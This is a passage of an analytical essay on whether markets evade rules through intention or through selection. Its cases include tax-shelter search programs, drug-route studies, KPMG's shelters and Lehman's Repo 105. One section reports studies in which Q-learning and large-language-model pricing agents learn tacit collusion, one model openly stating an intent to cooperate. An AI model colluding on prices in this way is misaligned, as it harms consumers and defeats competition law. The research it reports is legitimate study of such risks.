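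The designers still supplied a great deal. They knew about iBOB beforehand because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, had described it. They gave the program a hotel ready to be sold, a trust under Jones's control, promissory notes and the relevant parts of partnership tax law. Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that they limited the grammar to help the search, and that this is a sign that the model cannot find good schemes by itself. When they added two more partnerships between Jones and the hotel, the program found a version of iBOB adapted to the longer chain, but they had already worked out that version themselves. The program never produced a second sequence they had proposed, in which the trust buys a stake higher up the chain, but that sequence saves no tax, so the scoring did not favour it.

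People also designed the scoring. They multiplied the loss by the chance of escaping an audit because that is roughly what a tax evader cares about. Nobody inside the simulation has the evader's goal, but the formula serves the same function.

In a real market, clients might do the scoring by buying more of the schemes that save tax and abandoning those that lead to audits. Successful schemes would then spread, whatever their inventors had in mind. STEALTH is good evidence that this kind of selection can find a way around a rule once the parts are available. It also makes it more plausible that someone could stumble on a contrived tax shelter, since random recombination assembled one from its parts. But people who knew what the finished shelter looked like had chosen those parts. In practice, new transactions come from lawyers who read the rules, and no simulation of this kind can show that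 new transactions would keep appearing if those lawyers stopped looking for gaps.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software might also produce the result that a law is meant to prevent, even when its owners want only profit. Competition law generally forbids rival firms to agree on their prices. It is much less clear that it forbids what economists call tacit collusion, in which two firms charge high prices without an agreement because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut.

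Tacit collusion pays only if the sellers care enough about the future. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, he earns $18 that day, but a price war follows in which each earns $4 a day from then on. Let δ be the value today of a dollar tomorrow. Keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth more when δ is below 4/7, or about 0.57, so a seller who discounts the future that heavily will undercut.

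A program can learn to behave in this way without doing the calculation. Q-learning, a standard method of training programs by reward, keeps a table with an estimate Q(x, p) of how much a price p is worth in situation x. The situation may be the prices that both sellers charged in the previous round. After each round, the program corrects the estimate:

new Q(x, p) = (1 − α)Q(x, p) + α[profit + δ × best Q in the next situation]

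Here α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. If undercutting earns a good profit today but is followed by the rival also charging a low price, the last term is small and the estimate for undercutting falls.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and other economists reported that programs of this type could learn to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) counts their paper among a growing body of work showing that pricing algorithms can sustain tacit collusion without explicit communication. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for cases where learning programs produce prices above the competitive level although no human designed them to collude. It also reports that the older programs often need very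 long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them.

In such an experiment, the researchers set profit as the goal and choose the range of prices the program can try. Random trials provide the variation, and simulated customers determine what each price earns. Nobody has to instruct the program to collude, just as no trafficker has to aim to keep the whole trade supplied. So this seems a stronger case of an unintended result than STEALTH, whose formula directly rewarded avoiding audits.

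It is a weaker case of circumvention, however, because the programs are not responding to a prohibition. The simulation does not include the law against agreements, so the programs are never fined for fixing prices openly and then led to find a quieter way. They would arrive at the same high prices if cartels were legal. Their behaviour produces a result that the law was meant to prevent, by a route it does not clearly cover. To test whether programs would respond to a prohibition, a researcher could let them exchange messages about prices until they relied on the messages, and then penalise sending them. If the programs began signalling through the prices themselves, the case would be much closer to that of the traffickers who switched to the rivers.

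### Language models as sellers

More recent experiments use large language models as sellers. These models are trained mainly on human writing and follow instructions in ordinary language, so they can set prices without the long trial and error that Q-learning requires. But the sources of their behaviour are harder to separate, because they were probably trained on many descriptions of cartels and price wars. The ideas they try may come from people who understood collusion very well.

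A model's instructions can also supply an intention to collude. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) placed two copies of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, in a market for similar but not identical products. The copies set prices in three runs of 300 rounds, under two prompts that the study calls "collusive" and "competitive". The general instruction, which described each model only as a helpful pricing assistant, stayed the same. The study also tests whether further training on rational or moral preferences reduces collusion. Both steps treat the seller's goal as something people can adjust, through a prompt or through training. High prices under a prompt that encourages them would therefore be poor evidence that collusion arises without anyone intending it.

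Using two copies of one model may also make coordination look easier than it is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* criticises earlier studies for pairing identical or nearly identical sellers in highly simplified markets. It uses agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights, in a repeated price competition, and a mathematical model in which sellers can differ in their patience. Such differences could matter because, in the price war example, a patient seller with a δ of 0.9 has good reason to keep his price high, but an impatient one with a δ of 0.4 will still undercut him. Two copies of the same program with the same instructions are less likely to differ in this way than the agents of rival firms, which might buy different models and give them different instructions.

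Language models can also explain what they are doing, which neither a random trader nor a table of Q-values can. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared nine models in markets with two and three sellers and found that the most collusive one accurately reported an intention to cooperate. People dispute whether such a report reveals a real intention, and the answer may depend on how strictly one defines a mind. But when a seller states an intention to cooperate and then cooperates, the experiment is no longer a clear case of a market without intentions.

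## Statistical studies of what changes after a crackdown or a new rule

People who study a real black market usually have only totals, such as the seizures in a town or the boats that a border agency recorded. Unlike the designers of a simulation, they can't read the participants' instructions, so they can study intention only indirectly, by comparing the totals with what each account predicts. It is also hard to tell whether enforcement caused a change, because governments tend to send troops where they expect trouble, and the trouble that follows may have been coming anyway.

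### Close elections in Mexico

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, deals with this problem by studying close elections. President Felipe Calderón of the National Action Party (PAN) began a military campaign against drug traffickers in December 2006. Mexican mayors appoint the local police chief, and PAN mayors were more likely than others to ask for federal help. Towns where the PAN wins by a landslide probably differ in many ways from towns where it is unpopular, but a result decided by a few votes is closer to chance. Dell compared 70 municipalities that the PAN narrowly won in 2007 and 2008 with 82 that it narrowly lost. The two groups had similar incomes, populations and earlier levels of violence.

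After the new mayors took office, the PAN municipalities had about 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people than the others. Over 85 percent of Mexico's drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other. The increase occurred mainly in municipalities that one major organisation controlled and that bordered a rival's territory. Arrests of senior traffickers, though rare, were about twice as common after a narrow PAN win. Dell infers that crackdowns weakened the traffickers who controlled a municipality and that rivals then tried to replace them.

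This is evidence of attempted turnover, but the rivals were fighting for the same towns and may have expected the crackdown to fade. When new people take over an old route, the practice stays the same. So turnover supports the selection-based account only if the newcomers also work differently from the people they replace.

Dell also asked where the drugs went. She treated Mexico's roads as a network and assumed that each drug-producing municipality had a trafficker who sent its output to the United States by the cheapest route. The simplest version of the model measures cost by distance and treats a municipality as impassable from the day a mayor who narrowly won for the PAN takes office. Suppose a trafficker can reach the border in 500 kilometres through one town, 540 through a second or 700 through a third. If the PAN narrowly wins the first town, the model predicts that he will go through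 the second. This is close to the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the trafficker takes the next cheapest route, which need not look much like the old one.

Dell checked the predictions against seizures of marijuana, heroin and methamphetamine in places that had no close election themselves. When a municipality acquired a predicted route, the monthly chance of a seizure of these drugs there rose from 5.4 to 7 percent, and the value of seizures rose by about 18 percent. The monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent. More intense police searches along these roads should also have turned up cocaine more often, but they did not. Cocaine enters Mexico elsewhere and mostly travels by other roads. When Dell assigned PAN victories at random a thousand times, the resulting routes very rarely predicted seizures. Some of the results are weaker when the sample includes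 elections up to 2010, and the routes predicted by the simplest model then no longer have a statistically significant effect on the value of seizures.

The study therefore gives good evidence that crackdowns diverted drugs, but weaker evidence of how this happened. In the model, each trafficker surveys the whole road network and calculates the best route around the crackdowns. But seizures would show the same pattern if traffickers chose roads by habit, those on blocked or roundabout roads went out of business, and others copied the survivors.

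Dell tried a version of the model in which one person chose all the routes for each trafficking organisation or local gang. In a direct comparison, the version with many small decision-makers predicted seizures better, which fits other evidence that local cells make most day-to-day decisions. If even the organisations did not plan their own routes centrally, it is very unlikely that anyone planned the routes of the whole trade.

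Another version of the model adds congestion, so that a route costs more as more traffickers use it. For 15 percent of road segments in that version, making the road costlier would reduce the traffickers' total costs, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose 40 loads are going to the border, half through town A and half through town B. The road to A and the road out of B each cost a load as many dollars as there are loads on them, while the road to B and the road out of A always cost $45. Each load then costs 20 + 45 = $65. If a free short cut opens from A to B, every trafficker will go to A, take the short cut and leave through B, because the two congested roads can never cost more than $40 each and the other two cost $45. Each load now costs 40 + 40 = $80. If the police close the short cut, they save the traffickers $15 a load. A planner who owned all 40 loads would send only a few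 of them through the short cut.

### A model in which traffickers learn

Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, simulate traffickers who move cocaine through Central America and the surrounding seas. Their agent-based model, NarcoLogic, gives each simulated actor its own rules and lets a pattern develop from what they do. Traffickers weigh the profit from a route against the risk of losing the cargo, and interdiction changes their view of that risk. The interdiction forces also respond to the traffic, whereas the crackdowns in Dell's study do not respond to the traffickers' new routes.

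A much simpler example, with invented figures, shows how such rules keep traffic shifting between routes. A load earns $1 million if it arrives and nothing if a patrol seizes it. Shipping it costs $100,000 along the coast and $250,000 inland. A trafficker puts the risk of seizure at 10 percent on the coast and 5 percent inland. He expects a profit of $800,000 on the coast and $700,000 inland, so he uses the coast. After each shipment, he moves his estimate of the risk on that route a fifth of the way towards 100 percent if he lost the load, or towards zero if it arrived. One seizure raises his estimate for the coast to 28 percent and lowers his expected profit there to $620,000, so he goes inland. If the patrols follow him and seize a load there, his estimate for the inland route rises to 24 percent and his expected profit falls to $510,000, so he goes back to the coast.

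Magliocca and colleagues wanted to test whether trafficking spreads as a natural consequence of interdiction, rather than because interdiction is ineffective. They used what they considered the best available data on cocaine flows both to set the model's parameters and to check its output. They report that the model reproduced the "cat-and-mouse" dynamic other researchers had described, and that the timing and location of the simulated traffic were realistic. But they acknowledge that data on a secret trade are biased, unreliable or incomplete. The match is also weaker evidence than a match with independent data would be, because the same source supplied both the parameters and the check.

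The model's entry in a public library, *NarcoLogic*, states a more ambitious aim, to "compellingly demonstrate" that current efforts make trafficking networks more widespread, resilient and economically powerful. A follow-up to *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* combined simulated traffickers with a program that finds the best places to put patrols. More interdiction increased the volume seized but lowered the value of each seized shipment, because traffickers spread their cargo over more routes. The number of places they used either rose or stayed the same.

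NarcoLogic's traffickers learn because its designers programmed them to. The model's fit to the observed traffic therefore shows that purposeful learning could have produced that traffic, but not that such learning was necessary. To show that it was necessary, researchers would have to build a version in which traffickers keep fixed habits, losses remove some of them and newcomers copy the survivors, and then find that this version fits less well.

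Even that comparison might fail, because selection and learning can produce identical monthly shares. Suppose that each month 90 percent of river smugglers and 60 percent of air smugglers stay in business. Nobody changes method, and each newcomer copies whichever survivor he meets. The ratio of river to air smugglers then grows by half every month, because 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the river starts with 10 percent of the trade, its share over the next four months is about 14, 20, 27 and 36 percent. Now imagine another market with the same starting shares, where nobody goes out of business but everyone follows the news of seizures. Smugglers gradually switch to the river, and the ratio again grows by half every month. No test based only on the monthly shares could distinguish these two markets, but a list of who was in business each month would.

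### Inferring a smuggler's aims from the size of his boats

Economists sometimes infer what people value from what they choose. *Strategic choices of migrants and smugglers in the Central Mediterranean sea* (Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama, 2024) applies this method to people who smuggle migrants from Libya towards Italy. From 2017 the Libyan Coast Guard, trained and supported by the European Union, intercepted a growing share of the boats and returned the passengers to Libya. Smugglers usually collect fares in advance, so a crowded boat brings in more money immediately. But a crowded boat is less likely to get past the coast guard, and migrants ask around before they choose a smuggler, so a smuggler whose passengers are repeatedly returned to Libya may lose customers.

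The value of a boat of size n to a smuggler is, in the model,

U = αₙ + βₙp + ε

where p is the share of people leaving Libya whom the coast guard intercepts in that quarter. The term αₙ represents the immediate profit from a boat of that size, βₙ represents how much interception harms the smuggler's prospects when he uses it, and ε covers everything particular to the occasion. Under a standard assumption about ε, the chance that he picks size n is proportional to e raised to the power αₙ + βₙp. Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama estimated the terms from 1,851 incidents involving rubber boats between 2016 and 2019, recorded by Frontex, the EU's border agency. They set both terms to zero for boats with up to 50 people, as a baseline. For boats with more than 100 people, α is 3.849 and β is −6.511, so large boats lose their advantage when p reaches 3.849/6.511, or about 59 percent. With the corresponding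 estimates for medium-sized boats, the formula gives the following shares.

| Interception rate | Up to 50 people | 50 to 100 people | Over 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| 60% | 38% | 26% | 36% |
| 80% | 63% | 21% | 16% |

Frontex generally did not record the boats that the Libyans intercepted, and this omission could by itself shift these figures even if smugglers never changed their minds. Suppose smugglers always launch equal numbers of small and large boats, and the coast guard begins to stop 40 percent of the small ones and 80 percent of the large ones. Out of 100 boats of each size, 60 small ones and 20 large ones get through, so the recorded share of small boats rises from 50 to 75 percent. Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama acknowledge that they may overestimate how strategic smugglers are for this reason. They add that the coast guard's patrols were erratic, which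 should have let more of the unsuitable boats through.

A rough calculation suggests that this filter cannot explain the whole shift. If smugglers had kept to the mix in the table's first row, only about 2 in every 100 boats would have been small. At an interception rate of 80 percent, about 20 boats would get through, so even if the coast guard never stopped a small one, at most a tenth of the recorded boats could be small, compared with the estimated 63 percent. The interception rate is based on people, not boats, but adjusting for this hardly changes the result. The mix of boats leaving the beach must therefore have changed too, unless the estimates are badly wrong, which is possible because there were few incidents in 2018 and 2019.

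That still leaves open how they changed. The records do not link incidents to individual smugglers, so Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama treat each boat as if a different person had launched it. The same smugglers may have started launching smaller boats after they saw crowded ones come back. Or smugglers who always overcrowded their boats may have lost customers to smugglers who never did, perhaps because those smugglers could not fill a large boat. In the second case, the estimated utility function would describe which smugglers stayed in business, even if no individual smuggler weighed profit against reputation according to the formula.

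### Crossings that did not move elsewhere

Enforcement does not always lead to a substitute of similar size. Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama also estimated how the number of people who attempt the crossing depends on the chance of reaching Europe. If a fraction P of those on the Libyan route are rescued and taken there, the number attempting it each month tends in the long run towards

−10.58 + 28.01P

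in thousands. The corresponding figure for the western route to Spain is 5.32 − 4.31P, where P is still the chance of rescue on the Libyan route. When P falls from 90 to 50 percent, the first formula gives about 11,200 fewer attempts a month and the second about 1,700 more. So only around 15 percent of the lost crossings reappear on the western route. (The paper also gives the number of people deterred as 10,300, which would make the proportion slightly higher.)

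This estimate misses some diversion. Figures for interceptions off Morocco were not available, and the study did not count people who left from Tunisia instead of Libya as diverted, although departures from Tunisia increased. Agreements with Libyan militias may also have stopped some people from leaving, in which case the coast guard did not cause the whole decline. But the shortfall is large, and it counts against any general rule that a blocked market soon finds an equivalent route. Geography seems to have mattered a good deal. West Africans, who can travel fairly freely to departure points for either route, generally switched to the western route, while most North and East Africans kept using the central one.

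Failure to get round a barrier is compatible with both accounts. A person may want to get round it but have no affordable way to do so, and selection cannot spread a route that nobody can use. The failure mainly shows that the available alternatives limit what either process can achieve. Dell could not estimate how much of Mexico's drug traffic was diverted and how much disappeared, because nobody knows how much each route carried before the crackdowns or what share the authorities seized. She argues only that the crackdown probably did not greatly reduce the drug supply for long.

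### Who changes, how fast and how early

If researchers can follow individual firms, they can use the Price equation to separate the effect of firms switching from the effect of firms disappearing. If many firms switch, that rules out the simplest selection explanation, in which no firm changes its habits, though some may only be copying a neighbour. The studies of drugs and migrants could not apply this test properly. Dell had a map of which organisations operated where in early 2008, but no record of whose drugs the authorities seized in each municipality.

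The speed of a change is easier to measure, and researchers can compare it with the losses. If nobody changes method, and newcomers copy survivors at random, the ratio between two methods can change only as fast as their survival rates allow. Suppose 90 percent of smugglers fly, the air force stops 13 percent of flights, and the river is perfectly safe. The ratio of flyers to river users then falls by 13 percent with each round of shipments. It starts at 9 and reaches 1, where the two groups are equal, after about 16 rounds. If half the trade were on the river after two rounds, most of the shift would have to come from people who switched methods or newcomers who chose between them.

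Speed works as a test only in this direction. Deliberate change can be slow, because building boats and finding new partners takes time, and selection can be fast if the losses are severe. In the Mediterranean, attempted crossings closed about 40 percent of the gap to their long-run level each month, or about 87 percent in four months, which Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama call fairly quick. But the number of attempted crossings reflects migrants' decisions as well as smugglers', and a smuggler who has collected his fares and stayed ashore does not go out of business when the coast guard stops one boat. His losses come through damage to his reputation, which nobody has measured.

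A change that comes before a rule takes effect is the strongest sign of foresight, because losses under the rule cannot yet have driven anyone out. In April 2009 the British government announced that from April 2010 it would tax income above £150,000 at 50 percent instead of 40. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, estimated in 2012 that taxpayers had brought forward between £16 billion and £18 billion of income to avoid the new rate. Someone already above the threshold who took a £100,000 bonus in March 2010 instead of May saved £10,000 in tax. Company owners could do much the same by paying themselves dividends early. Similarly, American importers rushed goods into the country in early 2025, before new tariffs took effect.

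The British taxpayers or their advisers must have heard the announcement and acted on it. Behavior can sometimes suit a future event that nobody foresaw. Many trees drop their leaves before the first frost because frosts in the distant past killed trees that kept them, and a business custom could conceivably have a similar history. That explanation is implausible here because the top rate had been 40 percent since 1988, so few taxpayers could have inherited a habit suited to an increase. HMRC's figure is an estimate, since it depends on how much income people would have received that year without the announcement, and the financial crisis had made incomes hard to predict. Bringing income forward also works only once, so it tells us little about how people dealt with the 50 percent rate in later years.

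The absence of anticipation is much weaker evidence. In Dell's study, two to five months passed between each election and the inauguration, and violence did not differ significantly between the two groups of municipalities during that time. This does not show that traffickers failed to foresee the crackdown, because a rival who foresaw it had good reason to wait until the police had weakened his opponent. A better test would be whether shipments left the narrowly won towns before inauguration day, but Dell's model is built on the assumption that routes change on that day. The reports of new cocaine routes after the US boat strikes of 2025 do not help either, because they describe the traffic about a year into the campaign. By then smugglers had had time both to suffer losses and to respond to warnings.

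Even when participants clearly anticipated a rule, the market might have evaded it without their foresight. Testing this would require a similar market whose members did not know about the rule. A secret change in patrols would come close. If smugglers could not have heard of the change, and traffic still moved away from the new patrols at about the rate that losses alone would produce, selection would be the likely cause. If traffic moved only after the patrols became public knowledge, and faster than losses could explain, most of the change would be due to people who knew where the patrols were.

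## Court records and interviews on what evaders intended

A smuggler may tell an interviewer what he knew about the patrols, which monthly totals can't show, and lawyers and bankers often leave emails. This evidence can establish that someone meant to get round a particular rule. There is usually much less evidence about whether he also intended anything about the market as a whole.

### Traffickers who learn from experience

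Kenney's *From Pablo to Osama* draws partly on interviews with former traffickers. He attributes the resilience of the Colombian drug trade in part to how smuggling enterprises learn: they change their activities in response to practical experience and technical information, build what they learn into their procedures, and select and retain routines. In *When Criminals Out-Smart the State* (1999), Kenney had already asked why the Colombian government could not reduce drug production and transport by groups that were presumably weaker than it was.

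Learning of this sort is deliberate, but it is also a kind of selection. If a group sends five loads by fishing boat and five by container ship, and loses three of the fishing-boat loads and none of the others, it can give up fishing boats without understanding why the containers get through. It may credit a clever captain when the real reason is a short-staffed customs office. The procedure can also outlast the people who understood it. A recruit may unload before dawn out of habit, without ever hearing about the police operation that led the group to adopt the practice deliberately.

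Selection can also act between groups, if the police are more likely to arrest members of groups that learn slowly. This is compatible with Kenney's explanation, since he credits learning with only part of the trade's resilience. But interviews are a poor way to measure this selection, because a former trafficker knows much more about what his own group changed than about the groups that disappeared.

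Some smugglers build their own semi-submersible boats, which ride low in the water and are hard to spot. The designs vary a good deal because the builders rely on local knowledge and pick up ideas from one another. The Colombian navy changes its methods in response. Each builder intends to get past the navy, but he doesn't need a view on how the whole trade should do so. One criticism of US drug strategy is that for about 25 years it rested on a mistaken belief that a few huge, price-fixing cartels controlled Colombian cocaine. If the criticism is right, the trade had no planner for most of that time, although the Cali organisation may have come close.

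### How KPMG made shelters for hundreds of clients

Tax advisers leave better records. *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines four tax shelters that the accounting firm KPMG sold to more than 350 people between 1997 and 2001. KPMG earned over $124 million from the shelters.

The most lucrative was BLIPS (Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure), which created a paper loss that a client could set against his real income. Suppose a bank lends a client's shell company $20 million at a very high interest rate and, in return for that rate, pays the company a "premium" of another $10 million. The company puts the $30 million into an investment partnership, which takes over the loan. The client's stake in the partnership costs him almost nothing, because the partnership has taken on both the $20 million debt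 and the duty to pay the high interest, which is worth the other $10 million. For tax purposes, however, he subtracts only the $20 million debt from the $30 million and claims that the stake cost him $10 million. When he gives up the stake, he reports a loss of $10 million.

The bank took very little risk because it required the borrower to keep 101 percent of the loan proceeds on deposit as collateral. An interest rate swap reduced the high rate to an ordinary one. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the banks and investment advisers knew the transactions had no reasonable potential for profit.

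KPMG had made inventing such products a routine business process. In 1997 it set up a Tax Innovation Center, which asked staff to submit ideas on a form with questions about how clients would save money, who would buy the product and what fee it might earn. The centre set a target of 150 new ideas for 2001 and had received 122 by the end of May. A panel of specialists screened each idea for technical merit and likely revenue. The firm's national tax office then had to agree that the product would probably survive a legal challenge, and another department considered the risk to the firm's reputation. Unlike the random variants in STEALTH, these ideas went through what Curren calls preselection, because they came from people who knew the tax code and whose colleagues could reject an idea before any auditor saw it.

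The screening didn't always work as KPMG's manuals described. A technical reviewer resisted approving BLIPS for months, then withdrew his objections but wrote that he did not like the product and would prefer not to be associated with it. In *Statement by IRS Commissioner Mark W. Everson* (2005), Everson accused KPMG of wiping out clients' tax bills even when its own experts thought the transactions would not survive IRS scrutiny.

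A 1998 memo about OPIS, an earlier shelter, is more explicit. Promoters had to register tax shelters with the IRS. In the memo, a senior KPMG tax professional assumed that this rule covered OPIS but recommended that the firm not register it. He calculated that an average sale would earn $360,000 in fees and risk a penalty of at most $31,000, so it would be profitable even if the penalty were certain. He added that the IRS seldom enforced the rule, that no competitor registered similar products, and that a firm that did would be unable to compete. The head of the professional standards department told the subcommittee that he had advised registration. The head of the tax practice decided against it.

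The memo supports both accounts of evasion. Its writer intended to get round the registration rule, partly because he thought a firm that obeyed it would be driven out of the market. If he was right about his competitors, unregistered shelters would have dominated the market whatever KPMG did. However, he wanted the fees, which gave him a reason to believe this. KPMG also had a large ordinary business in audit and tax advice, so it could have survived losing every shelter client.

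### Replacements that came before the ban

KPMG developed OPIS to replace a shelter called FLIP, and then BLIPS to replace OPIS. It approved OPIS for sale in the autumn of 1998 and gave BLIPS its final approval in August 1999. The IRS published its notice against BLIPS in September 2000 and its notice against FLIP and OPIS in August 2001, so a published ban on the older products cannot have prompted either replacement. In that respect the sequence differs from the series of patches and relapses in Yudkowsky's example, which it otherwise resembles. KPMG may have expected the IRS to act, found a better design, or wanted something new to sell.

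KPMG approved the BLIPS shelter four months before the IRS acted against a similar shelter, BOSS, in December 1999. The IRS moved against BLIPS and other schemes similar to BOSS in its notice of September 2000. Like the resistance mutation in blackgrass, BLIPS already existed before the IRS acted, although people had designed it. The action against BOSS may have sent some clients to BLIPS, but it did not cause anyone to invent BLIPS.

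KPMG stopped selling BLIPS after the IRS notice. By 2003 it had more than 500 "active tax products". A firm with so many products may have little need to respond to each prohibition, because it can promote another it already has.

### Who planned what

The clients' intentions are harder to establish. They wanted to pay less tax, but the subcommittee's staff doubted that many BLIPS clients understood the transactions. KPMG's telemarketing centre in Indiana contacted thousands of companies about SC2, a shelter that used temporary gifts of stock to charities, and the firm sold it to 58 of them. The subcommittee's staff concluded that clients might otherwise have been unable, unlikely or unwilling to use KPMG's shelters. If so, the amount of evasion depended heavily on the intentions of a few designers and salespeople, which counts against calling it independent of intention.

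Unlike the spread of river smuggling, the spread of BLIPS was planned. KPMG designed the scheme, arranged the loans, set revenue targets and wanted many clients to use the product. It recruited 186, who together claimed losses of $4.4 billion. Some of the planning was even more concentrated. The IRS investigated one law firm, Sidley Austin Brown & Wood, for writing more than 600 opinion letters supporting 13 questionable products, including three of KPMG's.

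Even so, no one firm planned the whole industry. KPMG's sales targets covered only its own revenue, and Ernst & Young, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Deutsche Bank sold shelters of their own. Wachovia Bank first referred clients to KPMG for FLIP and later began selling FLIP itself, which shows the practice spreading between firms through people who could see how profitable it was.

In August 2005, KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million in return for deferred prosecution, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). The Department of Justice alleged that the shelters had let wealthy people evade at least $2.5 billion in tax, and it charged people including the former deputy chairman and several former heads of the tax practice. A judge later dismissed the charges against 13 defendants because prosecutors had pressured KPMG to stop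 paying their legal fees. The case is therefore better evidence of what the firm did than of what each partner intended. KPMG had told the Senate that it presented the four strategies under regulatory and market conditions that no longer existed, and that it no longer offered aggressive strategies designed for sale to multiple clients.

### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, stayed much closer to the transaction the rule covered. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), written for the bankruptcy court, explains how Lehman used a device called Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller.

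In a repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards, with interest. This is in effect a loan, so banks normally keep the securities on their books and record a debt. An American accounting standard that took effect in 2000 allowed a bank to record a repo as a sale if it had given up control of the securities. Under the standard, a bank kept control if it received enough cash to cover almost all the cost of replacing them. Repos typically met this test when the cash came to as much as 98 percent of the securities' value, and arrangements outside that range typically did not. In an ordinary repo, Lehman handed over about $102 in securities for $100 in cash, which is about 98 percent. In a Repo 105, it handed over at least $105, so the cash came to about 95 percent. Lehman concluded that it had given up control and could record a sale.

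A Repo 105 was otherwise almost the same as an ordinary repo. Lehman used the same documents, the same securities and mostly the same counterparties, and it still had to buy the securities back. The counterparties usually had not asked for the extra collateral. Lehman offered it to cross the accounting threshold, even though a Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo. This is a clear example of the nearest unblocked strategy, although Valukas did not decide whether the accounting standard permitted it.

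Exchanging securities for cash does not by itself reduce a bank's total assets, so Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts. In Valukas's simplified example, a bank has $27 billion in shareholders' equity and $800 billion in assets, of which $350 billion does not count towards net leverage. Its net leverage is 450/27, or about 17. If it moves $50 billion off its books and repays debts with the cash, net leverage falls to 400/27, or about 15. Lehman did this just before the end of each quarter, when it had to report its figures. It usually borrowed money again and took the securities back seven to ten days later.

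| End of quarter | Securities moved | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

These were large differences. Audit papers by Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, usually treated anything that moved net leverage by 0.1 as material.

To record a sale, Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that its creditors could not reach the securities if it went bankrupt. It could not find an American law firm that would give one. The London firm Linklaters gave an opinion under English law, addressed to Lehman's European arm. When an American part of Lehman wanted to use Repo 105, it transferred its securities to the European arm, which carried out the transaction. ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report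 Says* cites a report that there is no suggestion Linklaters broke UK law.

Edward Grieb, a former financial controller, knew that no American opinion was available and that some securities went to London only for these transactions. When Valukas asked whether this had worried him, he said he had "never linked the issues" in his head. He may have been protecting himself, but his answer could also be true, because in a large firm different people can each handle part of an evasion without considering how the parts fit together.

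### What Lehman's staff knew

Even given Grieb's answer, Lehman's use of Repo 105 was deliberate. In 2001, staff from its business, accounting and legal departments met for several months to consider how the firm could use the new standard to manage its balance sheet. Until early 2007, the bank mostly moved $20 billion to $25 billion at a time. Then investors and rating agencies began to worry about investment banks' debts, just as many of Lehman's property assets became hard to sell without a loss. The bank roughly doubled its use of Repo 105 and exceeded its own limits.

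Internal messages leave little doubt about the purpose. Ten days before the end of a quarter, one manager reported that "anything that moves is getting 105'd". Bart McDade, who later became Lehman's president, called the practice "another drug we r on". He had recommended a cap on it a week earlier, so at least one person who understood the evasion tried to restrain it. Martin Kelly, another controller, warned two successive finance chiefs that the transactions had no substance and could damage the bank's reputation.

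What Richard Fuld, the chief executive, knew is less certain. His lawyer said that Fuld did not know what the transactions were (Scott 2010, *Lehman execs manipulated data*). Valukas found enough evidence to support a claim that Fuld was at least grossly negligent, which does not require proof that he intended to mislead anyone. If a firm can be a group agent, Lehman may have intended to disguise its debts even if Fuld did not.

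None of these people needed to intend anything about the banking market as a whole. They wanted Lehman to look better to investors than its rivals, and that advantage would have shrunk if every rival had used the same device. One former manager recalled that Lehman adopted it after learning that other investment banks were doing something similar, but by late 2007 several employees believed Lehman was the last bank still using it. Valukas did not check what the other banks had done. If the employees were right, most of the market had dropped the practice while Lehman came to depend on it more, so Repo 105 is good evidence that a firm can evade a rule deliberately, but not that evasion tends to spread.

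### A chip-smuggling case

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a set of cases about chips used to train and run AI systems. American export rules restrict sales to China of the most powerful of these chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors said that between October 2024 and May 2025 he and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid who would receive them.

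In a related case, prosecutors alleged that intermediaries bought chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or countries such as Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious company called Sandkyan. False labels are hard to explain unless whoever ordered them meant to deceive inspectors. But a warehouse worker might have attached one because his supervisor told him to, without knowing that the chips were going to China.

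Hsu's plea is strong evidence of a local intention, but it doesn't show whether he cared how many chips China obtained altogether.

### Cases that leave no record

All these cases involve deliberate evasion, partly because prosecutors generally have to prove knowledge or intent to convict someone of smuggling or tax fraud, so they look for people who left evidence of it. A trader who broke a rule without realising it may receive a fine or a warning but is much less likely to face trial. A collection of convictions will therefore consist almost entirely of intentional evaders, even if they are a minority in the market.

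Written records introduce a similar bias. Suppose that, of 100 firms using a device, 20 designed it for themselves and 80 copied it without thinking much about the rule. If 90 percent of the designers but only 10 percent of the copiers left a revealing memo, investigators could find 18 memos from designers and 8 from copiers. Designers would then make up about 69 percent of the documented cases but only 20 percent of the firms.

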